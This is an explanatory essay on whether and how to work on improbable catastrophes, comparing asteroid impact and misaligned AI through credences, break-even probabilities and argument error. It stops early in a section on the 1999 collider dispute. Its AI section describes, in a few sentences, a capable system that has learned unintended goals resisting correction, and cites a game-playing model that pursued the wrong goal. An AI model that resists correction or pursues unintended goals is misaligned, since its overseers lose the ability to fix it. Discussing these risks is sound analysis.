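# Working on Unlikely Catastrophes Without Overstating Their Probability

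## The question and the two main examples

Some researchers spend their careers on disasters they think will probably not happen. An astronomer who searches for large asteroids on a collision course with Earth expects to retire without finding one. Some people who study how artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control expect a disaster, but others work on the problem full time even though they put the chance at a few percent or less.

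An onlooker may find it odd that the astronomer searches for large asteroids when she thinks none is coming. If she also asks for public money to search harder, the onlooker may suspect that she thinks the danger is greater than she admits, or that she has begun to exaggerate it because funders and journalists take more interest in likely disasters than in unlikely ones. To tell whether anything is wrong, one has to consider separately what she believes, what she does and what she tells other people.

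### Credence, expected value and stated probability

A credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A homeowner who thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that her house will burn down this year has a credence of 0.001 in a fire. She buys insurance even though she is nearly sure there will be no fire, and nobody takes this as a sign that she secretly expects one.

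The usual explanation for her choice runs through expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose that rebuilding the house would cost $300,000. Without insurance, her expected loss for the year is

0.001 × $300,000 + 0.999 × $0 = $300.

An insurer has to cover its own costs, so it charges more than the $300 a year it expects to pay out on average, say $400. In money, the homeowner loses an average of $100 a year by insuring. The policy is still worth buying if ruin would be worse for her than its dollar price suggests, so that losing an uninsured house would be more than 1,000 times as bad as losing $400. "Value" here means how good or bad an outcome is, and money is only sometimes a fair measure of it.

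A stated probability is the number or phrase a person gives others, and it may differ from their credence. When the homeowner's small son asks whether the house could burn down, she says no. Her stated probability is 0, but her credence is still 0.001.

A stated probability can also mislead even when the speaker believes it. In ABC News's *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026), Bruce Betts, chief scientist of the Planetary Society, which promotes space exploration, said there was a "100%" chance that a dangerous asteroid will hit if people do nothing. He said this might happen tomorrow or in 100 years. Betts may well believe the figure, because an impact is virtually certain over a long enough time. But he gave no time period, and the chance in any one year can still be tiny.

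### Three probabilities that people run together

"How likely is it?" can be a question about the catastrophe, about the work or about the researcher's own theory.

A homeowner buying insurance needs to think only about the chance of a fire, because the policy pays whenever the house burns. A researcher also has to consider the chance that her work would avert the catastrophe. It does so only if the catastrophe would otherwise have happened and the work stops it, so her chance of averting the catastrophe can never be higher than the chance of the catastrophe itself, and is usually far lower. For example, a researcher who puts the catastrophe at 50 percent and thinks her project would remove one ten-thousandth of that risk has a 1 in 20,000 chance of averting it. A colleague who puts the catastrophe at only 1 percent, but whose project would remove a hundredth of the risk, has a 1 in 10,000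 chance, which is twice as high.

The researcher's own hypothesis is also a separate matter. In 2022 NASA, the US space agency, flew a spacecraft named DART into a small asteroid called Dimorphos to see whether the collision would change its path, and it did. For four years, scientists disagreed about what the impact had done to the asteroid itself. Some expected a crater, some a new overall shape, and some no great change. Europe sent a probe, Hera, to look. Patrick Michel, who leads its science, said in IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) that the outcome was "all three at once". The deflection had worked even though anyone who backed a single answer was partly wrong.

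In AI research, too, a researcher's confidence in her hypothesis can easily differ from her estimate of the chance of catastrophe. She may suspect that an AI system's internal computations show a detectable trace when it produces a falsehood it has the means to recognize. She might give this hypothesis a 20 percent chance of being right, whether she thinks an AI catastrophe is likely or very unlikely. That 20 percent affects how likely the project is to help, but only loosely, because a careful negative result can spare other researchers a dead end.

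### Four things that can come apart in one person

A person's credence is also distinct from their decision to work on a problem, their motivation to keep working on it, and what they say about it in public.

People can think a catastrophe is likely and still not work on it, because they lack the skills or see nothing useful to do. Others spend their careers on a catastrophe they think is unlikely, because the stakes are large and few people are working on it. Their day-to-day motivation may have little to do with how likely they think it is or whether they think it is worth working on. Few people are motivated by a 1 in 10,000 chance per year, but a hard puzzle or a good team might motivate them.

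What a person says in public can also depend on what will win support for the work. In 2012 the asteroid scientist Alan Harris gave a talk on whether large asteroid surveys were worth their cost as protection. A short review of asteroid risk by Open Philanthropy (2013), a grant-making organization, quotes the science writer Emily Lakdawalla's account of the talk. Harris estimated that spending about a billion dollars on further searching over 16 years would lower the expected toll from 64 deaths a year to 33, which made the surveys expensive as insurance. He said "the hazard stuff might sell the program," but that the real value of the surveys was scientific. An astronomer who agreed with him could think an impact unlikely, choose the work for its scientific interest, and talk to Congress mainly about the hazard. She would not have to state a false number, but her audience would have an incomplete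 idea of why she does the work.

It follows that the onlooker's inference from "she works on it" to "she must think it likely" is a poor one.

### Asteroid impact

Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's. Small ones far outnumber large ones, so impacts are much rarer at larger sizes. The impact intervals below come from the National Academies' *Origins, Worlds, and Life* (2023), a ten-year plan for planetary science, except the one for 1-kilometer objects, which comes from a National Research Council report that Open Philanthropy quotes.

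| Diameter | Average interval between impacts | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 m | 50 to 100 years | Explosion in the air; the one over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 injured more than 1,600 people |
| About 40 to 80 m | A few thousand years | The Tunguska explosion of 1908 blew down trees across 2,000 square kilometers of Siberia |
| 140 m | About 20,000 years | Regional devastation, with the force of more than 60 megatons of TNT |
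| 1 km | About 1 million years | Possible worldwide effects, including lost harvests |
| About 10 km | About 100 million years | Mass extinction, as at the end of the age of dinosaurs |

In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) simulated the orbits of five million near-Earth objects of 140 meters or more for 150 years and counted three collisions with Earth. That rate, 4 in a billion per object per year, multiplied by an estimated population of 22,800 such objects, gives about 9 chances in 100,000 of an impact each year, or a little over half of one percent in a lifetime of 71 years. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on only three collisions; two or four would have given a yearly figure of 6 or 12 in 100,000. Two other recent studies that they cite put it at 4 in 100,000. Published estimates since 1958 have ranged from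 about 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 10,000 per year, and even the highest implies about a 95 percent chance of no such impact in a century.

Nugent and colleagues also found that an asteroid impact somewhere on Earth is more likely than a given person being struck by lightning. This compares an event anywhere on the planet with one that happens to a single person, so it does not mean that asteroids are the greater danger to the reader.

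Organized searching grew quickly in the 1990s. In 1994 a committee of the US House of Representatives asked NASA to catalogue, within ten years, every comet and asteroid wider than 1 kilometer that crosses Earth's orbit. NASA set up an office for the task four years later, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards*. Astronomers had largely finished the task by 2009. They have now found about 95 percent of these objects, and none of those found is a current threat.

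After the search, the estimated risk was much lower. Open Philanthropy reports that the expected number of deaths fell from over 1,000 a year to 91, according to the National Research Council's 2010 estimate. This figure is an average over very long periods, and in nearly every year no one dies. The estimate fell because astronomers had learned where most of the large asteroids were going, not because any asteroid had moved, and a credence should fall in response to such evidence.

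Progress on smaller objects has been slower. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of those 140 meters or wider by 2020. NASA missed the deadline, and by April 2025 it had found about 45 percent, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). In February 2026 The Washington Times (2026) reported that Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defense officer, put the figure at about 40 percent. The percentages shift partly because the total population is an estimate. The launch of NEO Surveyor, a space telescope built for this search, has slipped from 2026 to 2028.

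The full catalogue of near-Earth asteroids of all sizes held more than 42,000 entries by September 2026, according to European Space Agency data reported in Fraza's *Біля Землі виявили понад 40 тисяч астероїдів* (2026). About 2,000 of them have some calculated chance of hitting Earth within a century, usually below 1 percent. New observations can raise or lower an object's calculated chance within days, as they did for the asteroid 2024 YR4 in early 2025.

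Finding an asteroid helps most if people can then deflect it, and DART was the first test of deflection. On September 26, 2022, the spacecraft hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 meters wide that circles a larger one, at some 22,500 kilometers an hour. Neither asteroid endangers Earth. Military Aerospace's *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026) reports that the impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by 33 minutes, much more than the mission's scientists had predicted. The asteroid's speed along its path changed by only 2.6 millimeters a second. A push that small needs years or decades to add up to a miss, which is why early detection matters so much. Hera's first close images, released in November 2026, show Dimorphos tumbling chaotically, with a crater across one whole face and hundreds of loose boulders nearby. The method has worked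 once, and no spacecraft is ready to repeat it in an emergency.

### Misaligned AI

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Developers train a modern AI system by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to produce more that score well, rather than writing out its behavior line by line. During training, the system may learn to score well in a way nobody wanted, or it may learn a goal that matches the intended one at first but departs from it after training.

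In a weak system the result is a nuisance. The fear of catastrophe concerns systems that could outdo people at most intellectual work, plan over long periods and act with little supervision. Such a system with the wrong goals might resist correction, because correction would keep it from reaching them, and people might no longer be able to stop it. Critics dispute every step of this argument. Some doubt that developers will build such systems soon, or that training will produce lasting, dangerous goals. Others expect engineers to notice and fix the problem in time.

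Researchers can't estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe the way astronomers estimate that of an asteroid impact, by counting objects and computing orbits. They rely on arguments and on the behavior of existing AI systems, and their estimates range from well under 1 percent to above 50 percent. Surveys of AI researchers also show a wide spread. Many researchers call this number their "p(doom)", an informal term with no fixed definition of the event or the period, so some of the disagreement may come from people answering different questions.

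People generally agree that a large asteroid impact is unlikely in any given year, and the National Academies describe it as a "low-probability yet high-consequence hazard." People disagree about whether a catastrophe from misaligned AI is unlikely. The puzzle about working on something improbable therefore applies to a researcher who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 2 percent or 0.1 percent, but not to one who puts it at 60 percent.

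### How probable is probable enough?

One view is that a catastrophe must be highly probable to justify serious work on it, and especially to justify costly intervention to prevent it. People can imagine endless disasters, and a society that acted on all of them would do nothing else. The costs of intervening are also certain, while the benefit depends on a forecast. People who distrust abstract arguments about new technology add that a small probability derived from such an argument may not reflect any evidence.

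The opposing view is that the probability only has to be more than negligible. If the loss would be vast, a chance of a few percent is reason enough to act, just as a far smaller chance is enough for the homeowner. This view doesn't hold that any chance, however small, is enough. Some people who rate AI risk as high say they would turn to other dangers if they came to think it very unlikely.

Planetary defense partly supports the second view. Governments fund it even though the yearly risk is well under 1 in 1,000, and the NASA Office of Inspector General cites a poll in which six in ten Americans ranked asteroid monitoring among NASA's top priorities. But the program is cheap for governments. NASA's share had risen to a little over $160 million a year when the National Academies wrote. The probability estimate is also based on a census of real objects, and the remedy has been tested successfully.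 Someone who accepts the case for planetary defense could still refuse to slow down a whole industry over a 2 percent chance based on contested arguments. A research career and a restriction on everybody else's work impose very different burdens, and they may call for different thresholds.

The choice between these views also affects whether people are tempted to exaggerate. If a listener will act only on a high probability, a speaker who believes the risk is 2 percent but wants the listener to act has a motive to say 20 percent.

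## Working out how probable a catastrophe must be to justify the work

A cheap project that would remove much of a risk is worth doing at a far lower probability of catastrophe than an expensive one that would hardly affect the risk. The threshold therefore varies between projects, though people who hold either of the two views look for one that applies to every kind of work. Anyone willing to roughly estimate a project's cost, the loss it might prevent and the difference it would make can calculate a threshold for that project.

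### The break-even probability

Suppose that a catastrophe has probability p over some period and would cause a loss L, in dollars. The expected loss is p × L. A piece of work costs C and would remove a fraction r of the risk, which is its risk reduction share. If r is 0.01, for example, the work lowers a 5 percent chance of catastrophe to 4.95 percent. The expected loss falls to p × (1 − r) × L, so the work saves

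p × L − p × (1 − r) × L = p × r × L.

The work is worth its cost if this saving is larger than C. The lowest probability at which that happens is the break-even probability, p*:

p* = C / (r × L).

For the homeowner with the $400 policy, r is 1, because the insurer covers the whole loss. Her break-even probability is $400 / $300,000, or 0.13 percent, which is slightly above her credence of 0.1 percent. The policy therefore passes the test only if ruin would be worse for her than the $300,000 figure suggests.

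Suppose a $10 million research program is meant to help prevent a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people. If we value each life at $2 million, the loss would be $16 quadrillion ($1.6 × 10^16). The break-even probability depends on how much of the risk the program would remove.

| Risk reduction share (r) | Break-even probability (p*) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.006% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.06% |
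| 1 in 100 million | 6.25% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 62.5% |
| 1 in 10 billion | None; the program is not worth its cost even if the catastrophe is certain |

Someone who thinks the catastrophe very unlikely should still fund the program in the first row, while someone who puts it at 50 percent should not fund the one in the fourth. Two people who put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and 50 percent differ by a factor of 50, but their estimates of r could easily differ by a factor of 10,000. The disagreement about r matters more to the decision, though people spend much more time arguing about the probability of the catastrophe.

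The share r is also harder to estimate than it looks. A researcher might multiply the chance that her project succeeds (say 1 in 10) by the chance that the people who build the dangerous technology would use her result (1 in 10) and by the share of the risk that the result would then remove (1 in 1,000), which gives 1 in 100,000. Each factor is a guess, and if one of them is ten times too high, the true break-even probability is ten times higher than she thinks. She also has to leave out any reduction in risk that would have happened without her. If a colleague would have found the same result a year later, she can count only the benefit of having it a year earlier.

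### Asteroid searches

The judge and economist Richard Posner made a well-known calculation of this kind in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. A 2017 column in Insurance Journal goes through the figures. If each life is valued at $2 million, an asteroid impact that killed 1.5 billion people would cause a loss of $3 quadrillion. A British task force estimated in 2001 that the chance of such an impact was 1 in 250,000 a year, so the expected loss is $12 billion a year.

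The column compares this $12 billion with the $50 million a year that NASA's search program then received and concludes that the budget was far too low. That conclusion also depends on how much of the risk the program removes, because $12 billion is p × L, the most it would be worth paying each year to remove all of it. A $50 million program is worth its cost if it removes more than about 0.4 percent of the risk ($50 million / $12 billion). A search that found most of the large asteroids years ahead would probably remove much more than that, provided that somebody could then deflect one.

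The expected loss itself is uncertain. The astronomer Martin Rees once estimated that asteroid risk justified spending $1 billion a year, a twelfth of Posner's figure. Boslough (2019), in *Uncertainty and Risk at the Catastrophe Threshold*, traces that estimate to an impact that kills a billion people every few million years, with each life valued at several million dollars and a decade of world output added for recovery. The two calculations use similar losses from an impact, so most of the gap comes from the probability. Both figures would be lower today for large asteroids, because astronomers have now found nearly all of them.

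A more recent paper, *Evaluating Investments in Asteroid Detection Technologies to Prevent Catastrophic Impacts on Earth*, instead examines how much a life must be worth for a search to be worth its cost. Palley, Jose and colleagues built a decision tree with more than 200 branches for the possible sizes, impacts and responses. According to an account by the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, where one of the researchers teaches, they found that the smallest asteroids, those of 140 meters or less, now pose a greater combined threat than all those above 500 meters. Astronomers have located almost none of the roughly 150,000 small ones.

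The researchers then considered two telescopes. The Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile, at about $700 million to build and operate, was worth its cost if a life was valued above $1.18 million. Adding NEO Surveyor, at another $800 million, was worthwhile above $3 million a life. One US safety agency recently valued a life at $14.2 million, so both telescopes are easily worth their cost by American standards. Neither would be at $45,000, the bottom of the range that economists have inferred from past government projects. Rubin opened in 2025 and has other scientific missions, so the remaining choice is whether to keep paying for its asteroid search.

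### Spending to reduce the risk from AI

Economists have applied similar reasoning to AI, though they have no census of hazards to start from. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of its gross domestic product (GDP) a country should spend on prevention if people care only about their own lives. He compares the problem to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, though he grants that nobody knows whether that was the right amount.

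His model covers a single period of ten years, after which AI either kills everyone or does not. In the baseline case:

- the chance of extinction is 1 percent if nobody spends anything on prevention;
- spending can remove at most half of that risk;
- spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, or a quarter of the whole risk;
- a life is worth $10 million, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year.

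On these assumptions, optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Halving the initial risk lowers the optimum to 8.3 percent of GDP. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the optimum is 5.9 percent. Giving some weight to one future generation raises the optimum to 29.5 percent.

Since all these inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk at random from between 0 and 2 percent and varying the other inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third, mostly those where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, the best level of spending in the model is zero if the risk is 0.1 percent.

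The large figures are doubtful, at least in the March 2025 draft. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of output, or about $134,000 a person at the $85,000 a year that Jones uses. In return, each person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Jones values removing the entire 1 percent risk at $100,000 a person, which is less than people in the model would pay to remove a third of it. The draft's equations seem to include the benefit of ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption, which would make prevention look ten times cheaper than it is.

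The break-even formula gives a different answer for the same baseline. Spending a year's GDP costs $85,000 a person and removes a quarter of the risk of a $10 million loss, so p* is $85,000 / (0.25 × $10 million), or 3.4 percent. Jones assumes a risk of 1 percent, which is too low to justify spending that much. This does not settle whether money for AI safety is well spent, because nobody has measured how much a year's GDP would reduce the risk, and the first few billion dollars could reduce it much more per dollar than in the baseline.

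In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley are more optimistic about effectiveness. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war, 3 percent for an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics and 10 percent for one from AI. The combined risk is about 17 percent in a century, or 1.85 percent in a decade. An average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

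Their proposal is a package of measures, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, arms control and research on AI safety, that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over the decade. They assume that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

1. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion of at most 9 billion people would kill an American with a probability of at least 5/9, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
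2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it at 7 percent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The package therefore passes the cost-benefit test even under deliberately unfavourable assumptions. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

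The weak point is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit the present evidence, and they claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They regard that as a low bar, and it may be, but it is a judgment about r that they do not derive. It amounts to removing about 5 percent of the decade's risk for 1.4 percent of one year's US GDP. Under Jones's baseline, the same money would remove about half a percent of the risk. If the package removes the same share of the risk however large the risk is, its break-even probability on the cautious figures is about 1.1 percent a decade. To justify the package, a reader who puts the combined risk at 0.5 percent would need to accept the more hopeful estimate of what the measures can do.

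We can also learn little from this result about AI alone, since AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost. By the same arithmetic, $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by about 1 in 65,000. Shulman and Thornley have a separate argument for the pandemic measures that doesn't depend on unprecedented events. Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures would cost.

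People who are not yet born count for little in these calculations. Jones leaves them out of his baseline. Shulman and Thornley estimate that about 80 percent of the American life-years saved would go to people alive in 2025, and that those years alone are worth about $517 billion, which is still more than the cost. Some philosophers include the loss of all future generations in L, which makes L so large that p* is close to zero for almost any project. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government should not use that argument, because it would also require people alive now to make extreme sacrifices for minute reductions in risk.

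### How little it takes to deserve attention

A person can accept that a small probability may be enough without having any of these figures. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) sums up the idea in *Big Bang, Low Bar*: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. In the formula, p* falls in proportion as L rises.

Price wrote in reply to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. He argues that people who dismiss the risk have the heavier burden of proof, because wrongly ignoring it would be much worse than wrongly worrying about it. He takes a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms admit many healthy patients with chest pain because sending home one who is having a heart attack would be worse, and criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an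 innocent person would be worse. On this view, someone who says that AI poses no existential risk must be extremely sure, and an expert who finds the risk unlikely has not shown that others can ignore it.

Price takes his benchmark from commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could destroy the species. He also addresses Pascal's mugging, the worry that a tiny probability of a vast loss could seem to forbid almost anything. He replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

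The benchmark concerns how much risk a developer may impose on everyone else, not whether a particular piece of prevention is worth its cost. At a risk of 1 in 10 million, the $10 million research program would have to remove at least 0.6 percent of the risk to be worth funding. The emergency-room comparison also depends on false alarms doing little harm. Admitting a healthy patient occupies a hospital bed for a night, but halting a technology over a false alarm could deprive people of cures. Price's principle is a convincing reason to investigate a possible catastrophe, but a less convincing reason to impose burdensome restrictions.

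In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) makes a similar case from a few premises. Artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is possible, and a reasonable person should allow at least a 1 percent chance that it arrives within five years. Nobody can be confident that humanity would long survive its arrival, and even gradual progress could leave people with little control over their future. People should not neglect credible near-term risks of this kind. Chappell concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautionary measures, but leaves open which measures.

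The 1 percent in Chappell's argument is the chance that superintelligence is developed, so the chance of catastrophe is lower. If superintelligence had a one in ten chance of destroying humanity, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.1 percent. At that probability, optimal spending in Jones's model is zero, but a $10 million program that removes 1 part in 100,000 of the risk would still be worth funding, because it breaks even at a probability below 0.01 percent. Chappell's argument can therefore justify good research projects at a probability too low to justify a national program as ineffective as the one in Jones's baseline.

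The commenter fergusq made two objections to Chappell's post. The first was that superintelligence has far less than a 1 percent chance of arriving in any given decade and that current AI methods are not leading toward it. Chappell answered that the probability should be higher for a decade of surprising progress, in which a fair number of experts take the prospect seriously, than for a decade picked at random.

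The second objection would hold even at 1 percent. The commenter argued that the risk is not neglected, because AI companies, universities and some governments already work on it, and that nobody can do useful research on the safety of a technology that does not exist. Chappell said he did not know enough about safety research to reply. This is a serious objection about r, but it goes too far, because researchers can already study some relevant failures in existing systems. Shulman and Thornley describe an AI model that researchers trained to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game. When the researchers moved the coin, the model kept heading right, which showed that it had learned a different goal from the one they intended. The lessons from such failures may not carry over to much more capable systems, and an estimate of r has to allow for that.

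### The value of finding out

An asteroid survey may be worth paying for even if it will almost certainly find nothing dangerous. Suppose a survey costs $100 million and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding an asteroid that would otherwise cause a $1 trillion loss. A mission to deflect the asteroid would cost $5 billion and work half the time, so it would prevent an expected $500 billion in losses, for a net gain of $495 billion. A 1-in-1,000 chance of that gain is worth $495 million, nearly five times the cost of the survey. If the survey finds nothing, critics may later call it a waste.

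A report of no danger can have value too. Suppose that a company is holding back an AI system, at a cost of $1 billion, because it thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the system has a dangerous flaw. A reliable $10 million test would have a 98 percent chance of clearing the system, so it would save an average of $980 million in unnecessary delay. The test must be reliable because missing the flaw would lead the company to release a dangerous system with confidence. The test is also worth nothing as a guide to the decision if the company would release the system whatever the result.

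The main benefit of the asteroid surveys has been reassurance. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, notes that the surveys have greatly improved estimates of the chance of an impact over the next century. Boslough now puts the risk from asteroids about 10 kilometers wide at zero, because astronomers would already have found one on a collision course.

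The reassurance doesn't extend to comets from the outer solar system, because a survey lowers the estimated probability only of dangers it could have detected. Marks (2022), in *The Worst Case*, points out that astronomers could not detect a comet of that size until it was about as close to the Sun as Jupiter, and that it might then reach Earth in less than a year. Boslough agrees that comets are an exception but notes that large ones seldom come near.

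AI researchers are less able to get this kind of knowledge. Open Philanthropy called asteroid risk "extremely quantifiable", but AI researchers have no list of possible failures to check their progress against. An experiment can show that a current system has a certain flaw, but when it finds no flaw, researchers can infer less about future systems than astronomers can infer about an asteroid's path from its known orbit. AI research is still valuable as a way to learn about the risk, but that value is harder to calculate. It is greatest where a company or government has agreed in advance how it will respond to each result.

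### Choosing between worthwhile projects

If a catastrophe is more probable than a project's break-even probability, the project is better than leaving the money unspent, but it may still be much worse than another use of the money. Boslough mentions that migrant rescues in the Mediterranean saved 100,000 lives in 2014 on a budget of about $120 million, or about $1,200 a life. He also cites an earlier writer on asteroids, who noted that antibiotics at 25 cents a treatment could prevent most of the 3.6 million deaths a year from pneumonia. These costs are far below the $2 million or $10 million a life in the calculations above, so a project can pass a cost-benefit test by a wide margin and still save far fewer people than the best alternative.

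A person's exact credence starts to matter here. With r at 1 in 100,000, the $10 million program saves 800 lives in expectation if the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent, at $12,500 each. If the chance is 60 percent, it saves 48,000 lives, at about $210 each. Both credences are far above the break-even probability of 0.006 percent, but the program saves more lives per dollar than the Mediterranean rescues only if the chance of catastrophe is above about 10 percent. A donor who could fund the rescues instead should treat 10 percent as the threshold, which is over 1,000 times higher than the one she would use if the money had no other good use.

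A different decision-maker may have different alternatives. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $2.2 million for each American life it saves in expectation. That is poor value compared with the rescues, but they argue that it is better than many of the transport and environmental rules the US government already uses to save lives. It might be reasonable for a donor who can help anyone in the world to turn the package down and for an official who can only spend on protecting Americans to choose it.

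The factor of 60 assumes that r stays the same, but it may not. People who put the catastrophe at 60 percent often do so because the problem looks very hard to solve, and they should then expect any one project to remove a smaller share of the risk. If their r is ten times lower, the program costs about $2,100 per life saved, which is more than the rescues cost.

Some choices don't depend on the probability. If a researcher has already decided to work on AI safety and is comparing two projects of equal cost aimed at the same catastrophe, p and L are the same for both, so she only needs to know which has the larger r. She can plan next year's experiments with only a vague estimate of p, but its exact value matters when she compares AI with pandemics or malaria, or one kind of AI catastrophe with another.

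### Work that adds to the risk

So far r has been a positive number, but work meant to reduce a risk can also increase it. In planetary defense, for example, Marks notes that nuclear explosives are the only mature technology that could deflect or destroy an asteroid or comet 10 kilometers wide. Keeping them ready for launch would add to the danger of nuclear war, by accident or by intent. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned early on that any method of pushing an asteroid away from Earth could also push one toward it. Even a well-meant deflection could start a conflict. If an American mission only partly succeeded, it might move the point of impact from the United States to Moscow, and Russia might threaten to retaliate. Marks still concludes that governments should spend far more on preparing for the largest impacts, because he thinks a world without nuclear explosives would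 have no defense against them.

AI safety research can have side effects that add risk. A method that makes AI systems follow instructions more reliably also makes them more useful, and companies may then deploy more powerful systems sooner. A test that finds nothing wrong may make a developer less careful. So r has to be the share of the risk that the work removes minus the share it adds. If r is negative, the work does harm at any probability of catastrophe, and the harm grows with L.

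A project's side effects matter more when the catastrophe it aims to prevent is unlikely. If the chance of catastrophe is 60 percent, a project that removes 1 part in 100,000 of the risk lowers that chance by 6 in a million. If the project also adds a separate 1 in 10 million chance of an equally bad disaster, this cancels only a sixtieth of the benefit. But if the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent, the same project lowers it by only 1 in 10 million, and the side effect cancels the whole benefit. A researcher who thinks the catastrophe is unlikely can still have good reason to work on it, but she has to be more careful about side effects than a colleague who thinks it is likely.

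## When the probability is tiny or poorly known

A break-even probability is useful only to someone who can tell whether the true probability is above or below it. This is hard to tell when the estimated chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion, because nobody has enough experience to check such a figure. It is also hard when experts' estimates range from nearly zero to more than 50 percent, as they do for AI. And if the loss is vast enough, even a probability that everyone agrees is tiny can seem to justify a large sacrifice.

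### Argument error

Suppose that a careful scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's reasoning is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable*. Argument error is the possibility that the reasoning is mistaken, and a reader has to add it in before she settles on a credence. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, then

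P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Here P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the only part the report supplies. Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million. This is a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the likeliest explanation would be a mistake in the report.

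A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is a modest assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong for about 1 to 2 percent of the drugs they give, even though lives depend on it.

Mistakes can enter through the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete when he put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet from inside. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation error in which one piece of software used imperial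 units and another expected metric.

Argument error matters most when the reported probability is very low. A correction of 0.001 percentage points doubles a probability of 0.001 percent but barely changes one of 10 percent. Argument error also matters at the top of the scale, where someone whose reasoning implies that a catastrophe is 99.99 percent certain should lower that figure because the reasoning might be wrong.

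Ord and colleagues argue that people need not be afraid to drop a pencil, even though no argument is ever perfectly safe. Nobody knows of any way in which dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so refusing to drop it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. They also allow for error in their own argument. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10 percent chance is enough to raise the estimate to about one in 10 million.

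P(X|not A) is the hardest term in the formula to estimate, as Ord and colleagues agree. A bad argument for safety is not evidence of danger. If the feared mechanism is far-fetched, the chance of catastrophe could still be one in a billion after the argument fails, which would make the correction negligible. A second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions is often more useful than a better estimate of P(X|not A). If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the two are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

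### The collider dispute

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary atoms lack. If strangelets existed, were stable and had a negative charge, one might absorb the nuclei around it and grow until it had consumed the Earth. Most physicists thought that several of these conditions did not hold.

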